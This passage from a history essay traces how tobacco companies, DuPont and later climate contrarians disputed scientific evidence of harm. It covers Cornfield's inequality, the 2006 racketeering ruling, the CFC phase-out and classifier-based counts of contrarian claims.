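In another data set, researchers matched smokers with similar nonsmokers and looked at the 122 pairs in which exactly one person died of lung cancer. The smoker died in 110 pairs and the nonsmoker in 12. If smoking were harmless and the partners were otherwise alike, each would have died in about 61. A hidden trait could account for the gap only if it raised the odds of smoking more than fivefold and also predicted almost perfectly which partner died. *Stochastic Sensitivity Analysis for Matched Observational Studies* (2026) points out that this worst case is stronger than the genetic evidence suggests.

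Scholars disagree about how much Cornfield's inequality mattered at the time. Leppälä calls the 1959 paper a "deathblow" to Fisher's hypothesis. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* instead credits the time trends. Lung cancer had risen steeply within a few decades, after smoking became widespread, and a population's genes don't change that quickly. The most direct test was to compare pairs of identical twins in which only one twin smoked. Researchers who did this found more lung cancer among the smokers, but they published in 1996, too late to affect the debate.

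### Why the doubt outlived the answer

The companies could go on disputing the cause after 1959 because their position didn't depend on Fisher being right. They said that nobody had *proved* that smoking causes cancer, and no statistical argument could meet that standard if statistics did not count as proof. Like the Kehoe rule for leaded gasoline, this standard put the whole burden of proof on the critics. A 1959 magazine article, reproduced in *Diagnosis* (2022), reported that Joseph Berkson, a Mayo Foundation statistician, had said that no statistical study had yet defined the biology of lung cancer. That was true, but it was no reason to think that the ninefold difference had another explanation.

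The industry committee's scientific director, Clarence Little, suggested various other possible causes. According to the same article, he complained that a large study by E. Cuyler Hammond and Daniel Horn had failed to allow for sex, personality and previous infections. Hammond and Horn had followed only men, so sex could hardly explain a difference between the smokers and nonsmokers.

A 1960 industry review, apparently Little's, tried to make the case against smoking look absurd by listing the many illnesses that researchers had connected with it. As reproduced in *A Brief Review* (2018), the list appeared under a heading about cigarettes taking the blame for centuries-old diseases. It included emphysema, coronary disease, sterility and cancers of the mouth, larynx, esophagus, stomach and bladder. Kessler's 2012 opinion named nearly all of these among the harms that smoking causes.

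In January 1964 the Surgeon General's advisory committee, which had reviewed more than 7,000 articles, concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* (Parascandola, Weed and Dasgupta, 2006) found that the strength of an association was among the considerations that mattered most to the committee. Cornfield's argument also relies on the strength of an association.

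Five years later an employee of the Brown & Williamson tobacco company wrote the industry's most quoted sentence, "Doubt is our product". He explained that doubt was the best means of competing with the "body of fact" in the public's mind, and a way to establish a controversy. The document proposed putting defensive text into cigarette advertisements, and by itself it doesn't show what the whole industry believed. In the longer extract in SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal*, the author hoped that a controversy would create an opening for "the real facts about smoking and health", so he may have believed some of the industry's case. But the memo shows that he wanted a controversy for its commercial value, whatever the scientific merits.

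On May 1, 1972, Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying organization, wrote to the institute's president that for nearly twenty years the industry had used a "holding strategy" of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it" (SourceWatch reproduces the passage from the court's findings). He thought this was no longer enough and that smokers needed ready-made alternative explanations. One that he proposed, that smokers differ from other people in their heredity and constitution, was Fisher's hypothesis, which Cornfield had replied to thirteen years earlier.

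Tobacco companies cast doubt on the link between smoking and cancer to influence juries as well as customers. A company that admitted its product caused cancer would have given evidence to any sick smoker who sued. Helmut Wakeham, the research director at Philip Morris, recalled to the journalist Richard Kluger that the company's house counsel "continuously raised the specter" of losing a lawsuit.

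### One denial for each harm

In September 1999 the federal government sued the companies under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, a law written mainly against organized crime that also covers repeated mail and wire fraud. The trial began in September 2004 and lasted nine months, with 84 live witnesses and almost 14,000 exhibits. On August 17, 2006, Kessler ruled that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public. Because fraud requires an intent to deceive, she compared their public statements with their private documents for each harm. The table draws on her findings, the appeal court's account of the evidence, and a 1963 memorandum about nicotine.

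| Harm | What the companies told the public | Closest kind of objection | What they knew, and when | Position in 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer in smokers | There is no proof that smoking causes it | Attribution | Growing awareness from the 1950s; knew of a consensus by January 1964 | Largely given up in the late 1990s |
| Addiction | Smoking is a habit like others | Existence | A company lawyer called nicotine addictive in 1963 | Still disputed |
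| Harm from "light" cigarettes | They are less harmful than regular ones | Severity | By the late 1960s and early 1970s, knew that smokers compensate | Still claimed |
| Disease in nonsmokers | Nobody has shown a link to secondhand smoke | Attribution | The companies' own research from the 1970s | No company publicly admitted it |

Addison Yeaman, Brown & Williamson's general counsel, wrote the 1963 memorandum while assessing the Surgeon General's coming report. Frontline's *Addison Yeaman Memo* dates it to July 17. "We are, then, in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug", he wrote. The companies nevertheless publicly denied for decades that smoking was addictive. On appeal, they argued that the word "addiction" was ambiguous. The judges answered, in a passage excerpted in Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA*, that even a partly true statement can be fraud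 if the speaker means it to mislead.

Laboratory smoking machines record less tar and nicotine from light cigarettes than from regular ones. But smokers who need a certain amount of nicotine take more puffs, inhale more deeply or cover the ventilation holes in the filter, and end up with about as much tar as before. According to the court, the companies understood this while they marketed light brands to smokers who were worried about their health. Marketing to those worries implied that they had some basis, yet the companies were telling the same public that nobody had proved the danger.

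Company documents showed that tobacco companies believed public opinion on secondhand smoke might decide whether the industry survived. The companies feared that their own research would produce unwelcome results, and they jointly created the Center for Indoor Air Research to fund studies that would look independent.

In the 1980s the industry was therefore raising existence, attribution and severity objections at the same time, about different harms. Part of the sequence claim could still hold if each harm has its own sequence, but lung cancer, the most thoroughly documented case, doesn't fit. The companies kept to one objection about lung cancer for over forty years and did not move on to the others. They never seriously argued that the disease was mild, which would have been hard to defend.

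### How the public denials ended

The scientific case against smoking grew much stronger between 1964 and the mid-1990s, but the companies kept denying it. They conceded on lung cancer within a few years of losing control of their internal documents. Merrell Williams, who worked for a law firm that represented Brown & Williamson, took copies of thousands of pages. Copies reached Congress, and someone using the name "Mr. Butts" sent copies to Stanton Glantz, a tobacco researcher at the University of California, San Francisco. In July 1995 the *Journal of the American Medical Association* published a series on the documents, introduced by *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995). The companies could claim honest doubt while the files were secret, but once lawyers could read them aloud to a jury, the argument was about what the companies themselves had believed.

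State governments were by then suing to recover what they had spent treating sick smokers. In November 1998 the four largest companies settled with 46 states, agreeing to pay at least $206 billion over 25 years. The settlement also led to the closing of the Tobacco Institute and the Center for Indoor Air Research.

Liggett, a small maker of mostly discount cigarettes, had already admitted that smoking causes cancer and is addictive, put disclosures on its packs, and helped the state and federal governments against its competitors. Kessler found that it had withdrawn from the conspiracy. The other companies could no longer present their doubts as the view of the whole industry. In October 1999 Philip Morris acknowledged on its website an overwhelming medical and scientific consensus that smoking causes lung cancer.

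New products probably also helped persuade tobacco companies to stop disputing that smoking causes disease, though the evidence for this is thinner. A company can't easily sell a cigarette substitute as less dangerous while insisting that nobody has shown cigarettes to be dangerous. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report Clearing the Smoke* used internal documents to trace how Philip Morris and R. J. Reynolds lobbied the committee behind an influential 2001 report on products meant to reduce harm. The companies liked the report and planned to use its principles to shape regulation. By then they stood to gain from rules that assumed cigarettes were dangerous.

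The 2006 judgment came after most of this, and it cost the companies little. An appeals court had ruled in 2005 that the government couldn't use the racketeering law to take back past profits, and the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* described the outcome as "a largely moral victory". Kessler also rejected the government's allegation that the companies had deliberately held back less hazardous designs.

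She did order them to publish corrective statements on five subjects: the health effects of smoking, addiction, light cigarettes, secondhand smoke and the manipulation of nicotine. Her 2012 text began by saying that the companies had "deliberately deceived the American public" and continued with "Here is the truth". The companies fought over the wording until 2017. The statements appeared that November, eleven years after the judgment, without either phrase but with the facts about disease and addiction.

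### "Everyone knew but no one had proof"

In court the companies also had a defense that did not require denying the danger. The Stanford historian Robert Proctor analyzed it in *Everyone knew but no one had proof* (2006), a study of the historians who testified for the industry between 1990 and 2002. The defense combines two claims. The first, "common knowledge", is that people have always known cigarettes are bad for them, so smokers have only themselves to blame. The second, "open controversy", is that responsible doctors had honest doubts long after the 1950s, so the companies did nothing wrong in saying there was no proof.

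The halves sound contradictory, but even if they were, American federal rules would allow both, because a party can plead as many defenses as it has, "regardless of consistency". A defendant can't know at the outset which facts a jury will accept, so forcing it to choose one defense could make it give up a good one. The burden of proof also favors the defendant, since a sick smoker suing for fraud or failure to warn has to prove every element of the claim and the company has to defeat only one. The argument for acting on a risk is vulnerable in the same way, because it fails if any of its five premises does.

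The two halves of the defense also address different legal issues. The claim that the danger was common knowledge concerns what the smoker believed, and so whether she relied on the company's statements or accepted the risk. The claim that the science was still in dispute concerns what the company knew, and so whether it lied or should have warned her. Both claims could be true, because people often believe things that scientists have yet to establish.

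The better criticism is factual. Surveys over the decades found a great deal of public uncertainty about the risks, as Andrew Gelman's blog (2012) notes in discussing Proctor's later book on the industry. If everyone had known, it is hard to explain why the companies spent so much on telling people otherwise. In an earlier essay for *The Lancet*, available on History News Network as *Should Historians Be Working for the Tobacco Industry?*, Proctor granted that many people did know cigarettes were harmful, but asked whether this was true of 12- and 13-year-olds starting to smoke. He counted about 30 historians who had testified for the industry by February 2004 and two, including himself, who had testified for smokers. He therefore had an interest in the dispute, but he accused his opponents only of selecting facts, not of inventing them. One had testified that the only company documents he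 had read were those shown to him in cases he had worked on.

The defense that smoking's dangers were common knowledge outlasted the companies' public denials. A 2019 study of 318 closing arguments from trials held between 2008 and 2016, listed on Stanford's *Robert N. Proctor* page, found that this defense was still a key part of their case. This may help explain which denials they gave up first. A company that blames the smoker can admit that smoking causes lung cancer, and the admission even helps its case, since people can choose to take a risk they know about. Blaming someone who was addicted or who never smoked is much harder, and in 2006 the companies were still disputing addiction and the harm from secondhand smoke.

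## Ozone depletion: DuPont's change of position and the later revival of doubt

The tobacco companies disputed that smoking causes lung cancer for more than forty years. DuPont, the largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), disputed the case against CFCs for about thirteen years and then announced that it would stop making them. Politicians and commentators who did not sell CFCs then revived the arguments that DuPont had dropped.

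Thomas Midgley's team at General Motors, which had already put lead into gasoline, developed CFCs in the late 1920s as a nontoxic refrigerant. DuPont sold them as Freon. By the mid-1970s about half of the main CFCs went into spray cans and a quarter into refrigeration, and DuPont owned more than half of American production capacity.

In June 1974 Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, proposed that CFCs would seriously deplete the ozone layer, which shields life from harmful ultraviolet light. Lubkin (1975), in *Fluorocarbons and the stratosphere*, explained the mechanism. CFCs are so inert that they survive in the lower atmosphere and drift up into the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light breaks them apart there and frees chlorine atoms, which attack ozone in a cycle:

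- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
- ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the reaction unchanged, so one atom can destroy about a thousand ozone molecules before it ends up in a less reactive compound. Rowland calculated that if releases continued at the 1972 rate, the world would eventually lose 7 to 13 percent of its ozone. Because CFCs rise slowly, ozone would keep falling for ten years or more after releases stopped, so waiting to measure a loss before ending releases would make a larger loss unavoidable. Some effects might last a century.

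### The advertisement of June 1975

DuPont replied on June 30, 1975, with a nearly full-page advertisement in The New York Times. The company promised to stop making the compounds "should reputable evidence show" that some of them endangered health by depleting ozone. It said there was "no experimental evidence" that Freon had done so, and that even if the hypothesis was right, nothing significant would happen in the three years researchers needed to settle the matter. That year a spokesman estimated that industries connected with CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed more than 200,000 people. According to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), DuPont held that restrictions were unwarranted, given the uncertain science, and impractical, given the cost.

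Within a year of the hypothesis, DuPont was disputing the evidence, asking for time and warning about costs. Its promise resembled the one Robert Kehoe had made for leaded gasoline in 1925, though DuPont eventually kept its own.

DuPont was right that no atmospheric measurement directly supported the theory of ozone loss, and the Federal Task Force on Inadvertent Modification of the Stratosphere (1975) agreed that same month. Ozone varies so much from day to day and year to year that, the task force estimated, only a drop of 5 to 10 percent lasting several years could be attributed to human activity with any confidence. But the task force disagreed with DuPont about what to do in the meantime. It found "legitimate cause for concern" and recommended that regulators begin drafting restrictions if the National Academy of Sciences confirmed its assessment. It thought the restrictions could take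 effect by January 1978.

Campaigners often quote a harsher remark from that summer, that the theory was "a science fiction tale". Greenpeace's *Du Pont* (1997) attributes the phrase to the chairman of DuPont's board, citing a trade magazine of July 16, 1975. *The man who helped alert the world to a looming disaster*, by the campaign group EIA, instead attributes "pure science fiction" to an unnamed senior official. The remark would have been out of character for the chairman at the time, Irving Shapiro, a lawyer who thought the chemical industry's habit of publicly resisting environmental laws was counterproductive. Without a better source, it is safer not to attribute the remark to him.

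Skepticblog's *Reflections on another environmental debate* (2012) quotes Harold Schiff, a chemist who had helped to measure CFCs in the stratosphere, on three of the industry's objections. Industry representatives said there was no proof that CFCs reached the stratosphere, that they broke apart there to release chlorine, or that the chlorine destroyed ozone. By October 1975, researchers using balloons and aircraft had found CFCs in the stratosphere, at concentrations that fell with height much as Molina and Rowland had predicted. They had also found that hydrogen chloride increased with height, which was consistent with chlorine being released there. By Schiff's account, the evidence had refuted all three claims by the end of 1976.

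Each of the three claims denied one link in the same causal chain, so this was a retreat within the attribution objection. Schiff's list doesn't show whether the industry moved from one claim to the next or made all three together. Companies also suggested that volcanoes might be a larger source of chlorine. They paid for monitoring of an Alaskan volcano that erupted in January 1976 and called the results inconclusive.

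A publicist who worked on the campaign later said its purpose was to buy time for the industry to find another aerosol propellant before a ban (*PR: How the Public Relations Industry Writes the News*, quoted in *The Parrot and the Igloo Notes*). But shoppers and manufacturers began abandoning CFC propellants before the federal ban. In June 1975 the maker of Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using them, and other large firms followed. By the time the ban on most CFC aerosols took effect in 1979, sales of the propellants had already fallen by about three-quarters, according to Skepticblog.

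### When the estimates fell

In 1979 the National Academy of Sciences estimated that ozone loss would eventually reach 16.5 percent. The following year the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to extend its rules beyond aerosols and eventually ban CFCs. DuPont helped organize a trade association of producers and users, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to oppose the plan.

Over the next few years, the official estimates moved in DuPont's favor. The table gives the eventual ozone loss that different groups calculated. The figures up to 1981 assume that releases continued at roughly the rate of the 1970s. The 1981 figure comes from the Chemical Manufacturers Association's *The Chlorofluorocarbon Ozone Theory* (1981), which an industry panel submitted to the United Nations Environment Programme. The 1984 figure comes from *The Hole Story*, a 1992 article in the magazine *Reason*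 that made the case for doubt.

| Date | Who made the estimate | Eventual change in ozone |
|---|---|---|
| 1974–75 | Rowland and Molina | 7 to 13 percent loss |
| 1975 | Federal task force | About 7 percent loss |
| 1979 | National Academy of Sciences | 16.5 percent loss |
| 1981 | Industry panel, citing recent models | 5 to 7 percent loss |
| 1982–83 | National Academy of Sciences | 2 to 4 percent loss |
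| 1984 | National Academy of Sciences | Possibly a 1 percent gain |

The estimates swung because they depended on the rates of dozens of chemical reactions, which chemists kept remeasuring. In the autumn of 1974 one new measurement raised the predicted loss by about 40 percent, and by October 1975 two others had roughly halved it. The industry panel pointed out that several rates measured since 1979 lay well outside the academy's margin of error. DuPont did not invent the grounds for doubt, since anyone who followed the official reports in 1983 had good reason to think that the problem was smaller than people had feared.

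The industry panel's case for waiting was weaker. Its members argued that ground stations could detect a trend in ozone as small as 1 or 2 percent a decade and had found no decline. They said this "early warning system" would let governments delay until either the theory was firmer or a loss showed up. But the panel's own paper put the loss so far at 0.5 to 0.8 percent, too small for the stations to detect, so the theory also predicted a flat record. And because CFCs take years to rise, much of the damage would be unavoidable by the time the warning came, as a National Academy of Sciences panel had pointed out in July 1975.

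The monitoring also relied on a global average, although the panel expected the largest losses in the polar winter. According to *Merchants of Doubt*, a history of organized scientific doubt (Oreskes and Conway, 2010, excerpted in Sceptic Watch's *Ozone*, 2012), the British scientists who reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 had first seen the losses four years earlier but disbelieved their own results. So the first signs of the hole appeared at about the time the industry was recommending delay.

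DuPont meanwhile stopped funding its research on substitutes. By the late 1970s its scientists had identified several, but all were too toxic or too expensive. Richard Heckert, who later became chairman, wrote that they "could never hope to compete" with CFCs on price. He was right as long as CFCs remained legal, but only regulation could change that, and DuPont was opposing it.

### From limits to a phase-out

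The ozone hole surprised scientists on every side of the debate. They had expected a slow global thinning, but the British team found that about 40 percent of the ozone over its station was disappearing each Antarctic spring. Researchers disagreed about whether chlorine or a natural process was responsible, but the image of a hole drew more public attention than a gradual decline had.

CFC production was also growing again. Spray cans used half as much CFC in 1985 as in 1976, but refrigeration, car air conditioning and foams had taken up most of the difference. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, ran the standard models with growing production and found significant ozone losses in almost every case. DuPont's managers accepted their conclusion that the world should hold production at existing levels.

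In September, after the Alliance had announced its change of policy, DuPont published a position statement signed by Joseph Glas, the head of its Freon division. The company still maintained that current emissions posed no immediate hazard and that global ozone had shown no persistent change in twenty years. But it concluded that it would be "prudent to limit worldwide emissions" and supported an international treaty. Glas thought substitutes could be available in volume in about five years if there were incentives to make them.

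DuPont had treated uncertainty as a reason to wait because it expected researchers to settle the question within a few years. It now expected the uncertainty to last for decades, so waiting would mean letting production grow without knowing what growth rate was safe. DuPont gave up part of the urgency objection without conceding that CFCs had done any harm. Glas didn't mention the ozone hole, and the journal editor who printed his statement added a footnote directing readers to Rowland's views and a report from the American ozone expedition to Antarctica.

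The industry still opposed the United States acting alone. Richard Barnett, the Alliance's chairman, wrote in The New York Times in November 1986 that American controls alone would do little for the environment and could damage the country's competitive position. This was a delay argument, since he accepted the problem but wanted other countries to act too. In September 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC production by about the end of the century. DuPont supported the treaty, though it said the science justified a limit and not an immediate reduction.

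That autumn, American research planes flying into the hole found chlorine monoxide, the compound that chlorine forms when it destroys ozone. This was strong evidence against natural explanations. Even so, Heckert wrote to U.S. senators on March 4, 1988, that the science "does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". He added that nobody had measured how much CFCs had contributed to any change in ozone. He also repeated the 1975 promise in the letter, which Greenpeace's paper reproduces.

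The Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, reported on March 15 that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent, and by up to 6 percent in winter. McFarland was its only member from industry. He and Steed recommended ending nearly all CFC production, and senior managers accepted within a week. DuPont announced the phase-out in a policy statement dated March 24, twenty days after Heckert's letter.

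### Why DuPont changed its position

DuPont attributed its change of position to the science. Heckert said later that once hard evidence appeared "we didn't hesitate to act", and a colleague, Dwight Bedsole, told Congress that nobody had discussed money in the week of the decision. The speed of the decision in March 1988 supports their account. DuPont had asked for evidence of ozone depletion, and the Ozone Trends Panel had measured depletion well outside Antarctica. Kevin Fay, who directed the Alliance in the 1980s, gave a similar account of the industry's earlier change. He testified in 1995 that in 1980 industry had expected rigorous analysis to disprove the theory, and that taking part in a 1986 scientific assessment changed its view (AIP's *Representatives Question Science Behind CFC Phaseout* (1995)).

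Other dates fit the scientific explanation less well. The academy's 1979 estimate of 16.5 percent was the highest official one, and DuPont responded by organizing an opposition. It dropped its research on substitutes soon after the estimates fell. So, at least until 1986, the company reacted faster to reassuring science than to alarming science. Heckert's letter came several months after the planes had found chlorine monoxide in the hole. He may have thought that a hole over Antarctica was weak evidence about ozone elsewhere, but his later claim that DuPont never hesitated is too strong.

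The threat of domestic regulation explains more about DuPont's change of position in 1986. By then EPA officials were saying that only an immediate 85 percent cut in production would stop chlorine from building up, and Steed and Fay thought strict American rules were inevitable unless industry acted. DuPont had fought a ban the EPA proposed in 1980, but the political risk was greater after the ozone hole made the news. DuPont had also learned the disadvantage of being regulated alone. U.S. producers had lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market because of the American aerosol ban, while European companies kept selling CFCs for spray cans. A treaty would bind those competitors too. DuPont supported the Montreal Protocol only after U.S. officials could assure it that European producers would not gain an advantage.

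Maxwell and Briscoe explain DuPont's change of position mainly by profit. American producers had excess capacity after the aerosol ban, and CFC prices, adjusted for inflation, did not rise for more than a decade. The substitutes were harder to make, so fewer companies could compete, and DuPont expected them to sell for 5 to 10 times the price of the main CFCs. Customers would pay that only if governments restricted the cheaper product. Glas spoke of "a tremendous market potential" once regulation had eliminated most of a $3 billion business.

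This explains why DuPont could afford to change its position, but not why it did so in 1986. Profits on CFCs had been poor since the late 1970s, and DuPont knew of possible substitutes by 1980, the year it helped start the Alliance. The prospect of higher profits became a reason to support regulation only when regulation seemed likely anyway.

Mostafa Tolba, who headed the United Nations Environment Programme, gave a variant of the profit explanation in 1990, when he said that the industry supported the treaty because patents no longer protected CFCs. DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents had not influenced the company's decision. They had an interest in saying so, but the dates support their account. CFCs dated from the 1920s, so patents on the compounds themselves would have run out decades before 1986. Their expiry helps to explain why CFCs had become a cheap commodity,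 but not why DuPont changed its position in 1986.

Maxwell and Briscoe therefore regard 1986 as the real turning point and think the phase-out announcement sped up a move already under way. Their view can be reconciled with Heckert's letter denying the case for dramatic cuts, because DuPont had wanted 20 to 30 years for the change, and a chairman planning a slow exit could still argue against a fast one. On that reading, economics and the threat of regulation led DuPont to leave the business, and the panel's measurements made it leave sooner.

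### What the phase-out cost

The $8 billion that DuPont's spokesman cited in 1975 was the annual economic contribution of industries connected with CFCs. Restrictions would have cost that much only if those industries had shut down and nothing had replaced them, but people switched to pump sprays and roll-on deodorants. Later figures had the same flaw. In 1986 Barnett estimated that Americans owned equipment worth more than $128 billion that relied on CFCs, but few owners would have to scrap it if they could still get refrigerant for repairs.

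DuPont kept warning about costs even after it had agreed to stop making CFCs. In January 1990 it testified that moving the deadline up to July 1, 1996, would cause "severe economic and social disruption" (quoted by the Cry Wolf Project, which collects such predictions). In 1991 its executives encouraged the EPA to speed up the timetable. President George H. W. Bush then set the American deadline at the end of 1995, six months before the date DuPont had warned against.

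In 1997, Maxwell and Briscoe reported that the price of the substitutes had not been a major problem, because CFCs made up only a small part of the cost of most products. If a $500 refrigerator contains a dollar's worth of CFC, a substitute at ten times the price adds nine dollars. Demand for CFCs fell faster than DuPont had expected. DuPont had hoped to sell a new solvent to electronics firms, but they switched to cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions or redesigned the process so that no cleaning was necessary. That undercut the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business.

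Maxwell and Briscoe don't give a total cost for the phase-out, so their evidence can't be compared directly with the $8 billion figure. They also thought the cost of adapting equipment was manageable only if industry could spread it over time, which was partly DuPont's point. One of the main substitutes, HFC-134a, turned out to be a strong greenhouse gas. The warnings of disruption were wrong for the deadline that governments set, but an immediate ban in 1975 was never tried, so its effect on refrigeration is unknown.

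DuPont's record gives the sequence claim limited support. After March 1988 the company no longer disputed that CFCs were harming the ozone layer, and its remaining objections were about the pace and cost of the phase-out. These are the last two kinds on the list, but DuPont had already raised both in 1975.

### Doubt after the treaty

S. Fred Singer, a physicist who was chief scientist at the Department of Transportation in the late 1980s, attacked the "ozone scare" in The Wall Street Journal in April 1987, before the treaty. He pointed out, correctly, that skin cancer has many causes, from heredity to moving to sunnier states, but ozone loss would add to the existing cases. Over the next two years he argued that natural cooling of the stratosphere had caused the ozone hole and that CFC substitutes might be toxic, flammable and less efficient. He was making both the attribution and feasibility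 objections while DuPont was giving up the attribution objection.

Also in 1987, the press reported that Donald Hodel, President Reagan's interior secretary, favored a "personal protection plan" of hats, sunglasses and long sleeves. The plan amounted to conceding that ozone loss might be harmful while leaving individuals to protect themselves. Newspapers ridiculed it, and The New York Times asked whether cows would wear sunglasses too.

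The existence and attribution objections then spread beyond Singer. In *Trashing the Planet* (1990), Dixy Lee Ray, a zoologist and former chair of the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote that the 1976 eruption of Mount St. Augustine in Alaska had put 570 times as much chlorine into the stratosphere as a year's world production of chlorine and CFCs. A 1980 paper in *Science* had estimated that the eruption contributed about as much as one year of CFC production. Even by that estimate, Ray's figure was hundreds of times too high. The 1980 estimate was itself doubtful because it was based on the chlorine in fallen ash, with no measurement of how much reached the stratosphere.

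Rowland answered the volcano argument in a 1993 address, which Oreskes and Conway summarize. The 1982 eruption of El Chichón in Mexico raised stratospheric hydrogen chloride by less than 10 percent, and the much larger eruption of Pinatubo in 1991 raised it by even less. Hydrogen chloride also rose steadily between the two eruptions, although no other explosive eruption occurred, so volcanoes could not be its main source.

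Taubes (1993) reported in *The ozone backlash* that researchers faced attacks almost everywhere they went, even as the evidence that CFCs deplete ozone grew stronger. The radio host Rush Limbaugh regularly told his audience that the theory was a hoax. At a scientific forum before the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, Molina had to speak after a Brazilian meteorologist who called the theory a sham (New Statesman, 2012).

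The June 1992 Reason article was a more careful version of the case. Its author raised three objections together, arguing that global ozone might not be falling at all, that ocean temperatures might explain some of any decline, and that a 5 percent loss would expose an American to about as much extra ultraviolet light as moving 60 miles south. Some of the evidence was fair. NASA had warned that February that an ozone hole might open over the United States, and none had. Meters at eight American stations had recorded a decline in ultraviolet light between 1974 and 1985.

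But moving 60 miles south is a small risk for one person, and ozone loss would impose it on nearly everyone. The article also cited the EPA's estimate that each 1 percent of ozone lost would raise non-melanoma skin cancers by 3 percent, so a 5 percent loss would raise them by about 15 percent. A dermatologist quoted in the article thought the EPA's extrapolations unreliable, and these cancers seldom kill, so the article had some grounds for calling the effect small.

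Singer's complaint about the Ozone Trends Panel was much weaker. In 1991 he faulted it for relying on ground stations, arguing that satellite data were more accurate. But the satellite data had shown larger losses, so the panel's choice made CFCs look less harmful. The panel had set the satellite data aside because it concluded that the instruments were deteriorating in orbit.

If the sequence claim is right, abandoned objections should seldom return. The ozone objections came back within a few years, but mostly from people who had never abandoned them. Oreskes and Conway argue that Singer and his allies were defending free markets and saw environmental regulation as a step toward socialism. A DuPont manager could weigh the evidence against the price of a substitute, but critics who opposed the treaty on principle had no substitute to sell and so lacked that commercial reason to change position.

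On September 20, 1995, three months before the American phase-out deadline, a House science subcommittee held a hearing on the evidence. Tom DeLay, the House majority whip, and John Doolittle had introduced bills to delay or cancel the phase-out. Singer testified that there was no scientific consensus on ozone depletion. Robert Watson, a White House science official who had helped lead the international assessments, replied that hundreds of scientists had taken part, including some who had begun as skeptics.

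DuPont had helped create Fay's organization to fight the EPA, but Fay sided with Watson. When DeLay was asked that year where he got his views on ozone, he said they came from "reading people like Fred Singer". A few weeks later Rowland and Molina shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Paul Crutzen, and Singer accused the Swedish academy of making a political statement. The phase-out took effect on schedule at the end of the year. In 2000, Patrick Michaels, a climatologist at the University of Virginia, was still blaming volcanoes for ozone depletion.

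## Climate change: counting the objections over time

Opponents of climate action have published so much online since the 1990s that several teams have counted their arguments, first by hand and later with trained software. Researchers can therefore say how common each objection was in a given year. Historians can date the objections to regulating lead, cigarettes and CFCs from letters and court files, but they can't say how common each one was in a given year.

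### 224 documents from the 1990s

In 1998 the sociologists McCright and Dunlap searched the websites of the leading American conservative think tanks for anything written about global warming since 1990. For *Challenging Global Warming as a Social Problem* (2000), they coded 224 documents from 14 organizations. Of these, 71 percent attacked the evidence for global warming, 13 percent argued that warming would be beneficial, and 62 percent argued that policies against it would do more harm than good.

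The percentages add up to more than 100 because a document could make several arguments. Of the 224 documents, 159 attacked the evidence and 139 attacked the policies, so at least 74, a third, did both. A Hoover Institution publication made two objections in one sentence, saying that global warming, "if it were to occur, would probably benefit most Americans".

By 1997, the think tanks were already raising existence, severity and feasibility objections together, as the repertoire view predicts. But 166 of the documents date from that year, when governments were negotiating the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gas emissions, so the count is close to a snapshot and can't show a trend. The same researchers later reported in *Defeating Kyoto* (McCright and Dunlap, 2003) that the existence of global warming became more contested in American policy debates of the late 1990s as scientific agreement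 grew, which runs against the sequence claim.

### How software counts claims

There was soon too much material for researchers to read it all. In *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change*, Coan, Boussalis and colleagues (2021) gathered 255,449 documents that 20 conservative think tanks and 33 blogs published between 1998 and 2020. They worked in four steps to find contrarian claims, meaning statements that oppose mainstream climate science or climate policy.

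1. They wrote a taxonomy, a sorted list of claims. They began with Skeptical Science's list of climate myths and Rahmstorf's three kinds of skeptic, then read thousands of randomly chosen paragraphs, adding and merging claims until the list settled. It has five main categories: it's not happening, it's not us, it's not bad, solutions won't work, and climate science or scientists are unreliable. Beneath these are 27 narrower claims.
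2. Volunteers labeled tens of thousands of paragraphs by hand. At least three people labeled each paragraph without knowing who had written it, and the majority decided.
3. The researchers trained a classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples which words go with which claim.
4. They ran it on about 4.6 million paragraphs. It found a contrarian claim in 515,005 of them, and the researchers worked out what share of these fell into each category in each year.

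Labeling is difficult. When 60 undergraduates tried it, their agreement averaged 0.19 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers replaced them with 30 volunteers from Skeptical Science, who knew the arguments well but were committed opponents of the people whose writing they labeled. On test paragraphs that contained a contrarian claim, the volunteers picked the right category at least 86 percent of the time. On paragraphs that contained none, they were right only half the time. On a test set that the researchers had corrected, the classifier recognized 95 percent of the paragraphs without a claim.

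The classifier is weakest on arguments about policy. It caught 80 to 92 percent of the paragraphs in each of the three categories that deny the problem, 75 percent of the attacks on science and scientists, and only 64 percent of the claims that solutions won't work. The true share of objections to solutions is therefore probably higher than the published one. If the classifier missed them at about the same rate every year, the published trend would still be right.

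Four of the categories correspond to the existence, attribution, severity and feasibility objections. No category covers the urgency objection, so these counts can't be used to test the last step of the sequence. Attacks on science and scientists fall outside the five objections. Calling climatologists corrupt doesn't deny any particular premise, but it gives people a reason to distrust the evidence for several of them.

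### Think tanks and blogs, 1998 to 2020

In the early years, the think tanks attacked solutions about as often as they attacked climate science and scientists. After 2008, they attacked solutions more often through the end of the data. Claims that warming isn't happening, isn't human-made or isn't bad were a minority throughout and were stable or falling in recent years. Blogs made these claims more often than think tanks did, but most of the blogs' claims attacked science and scientists. The blogs' attacks on policy rose over the last decade of the period.

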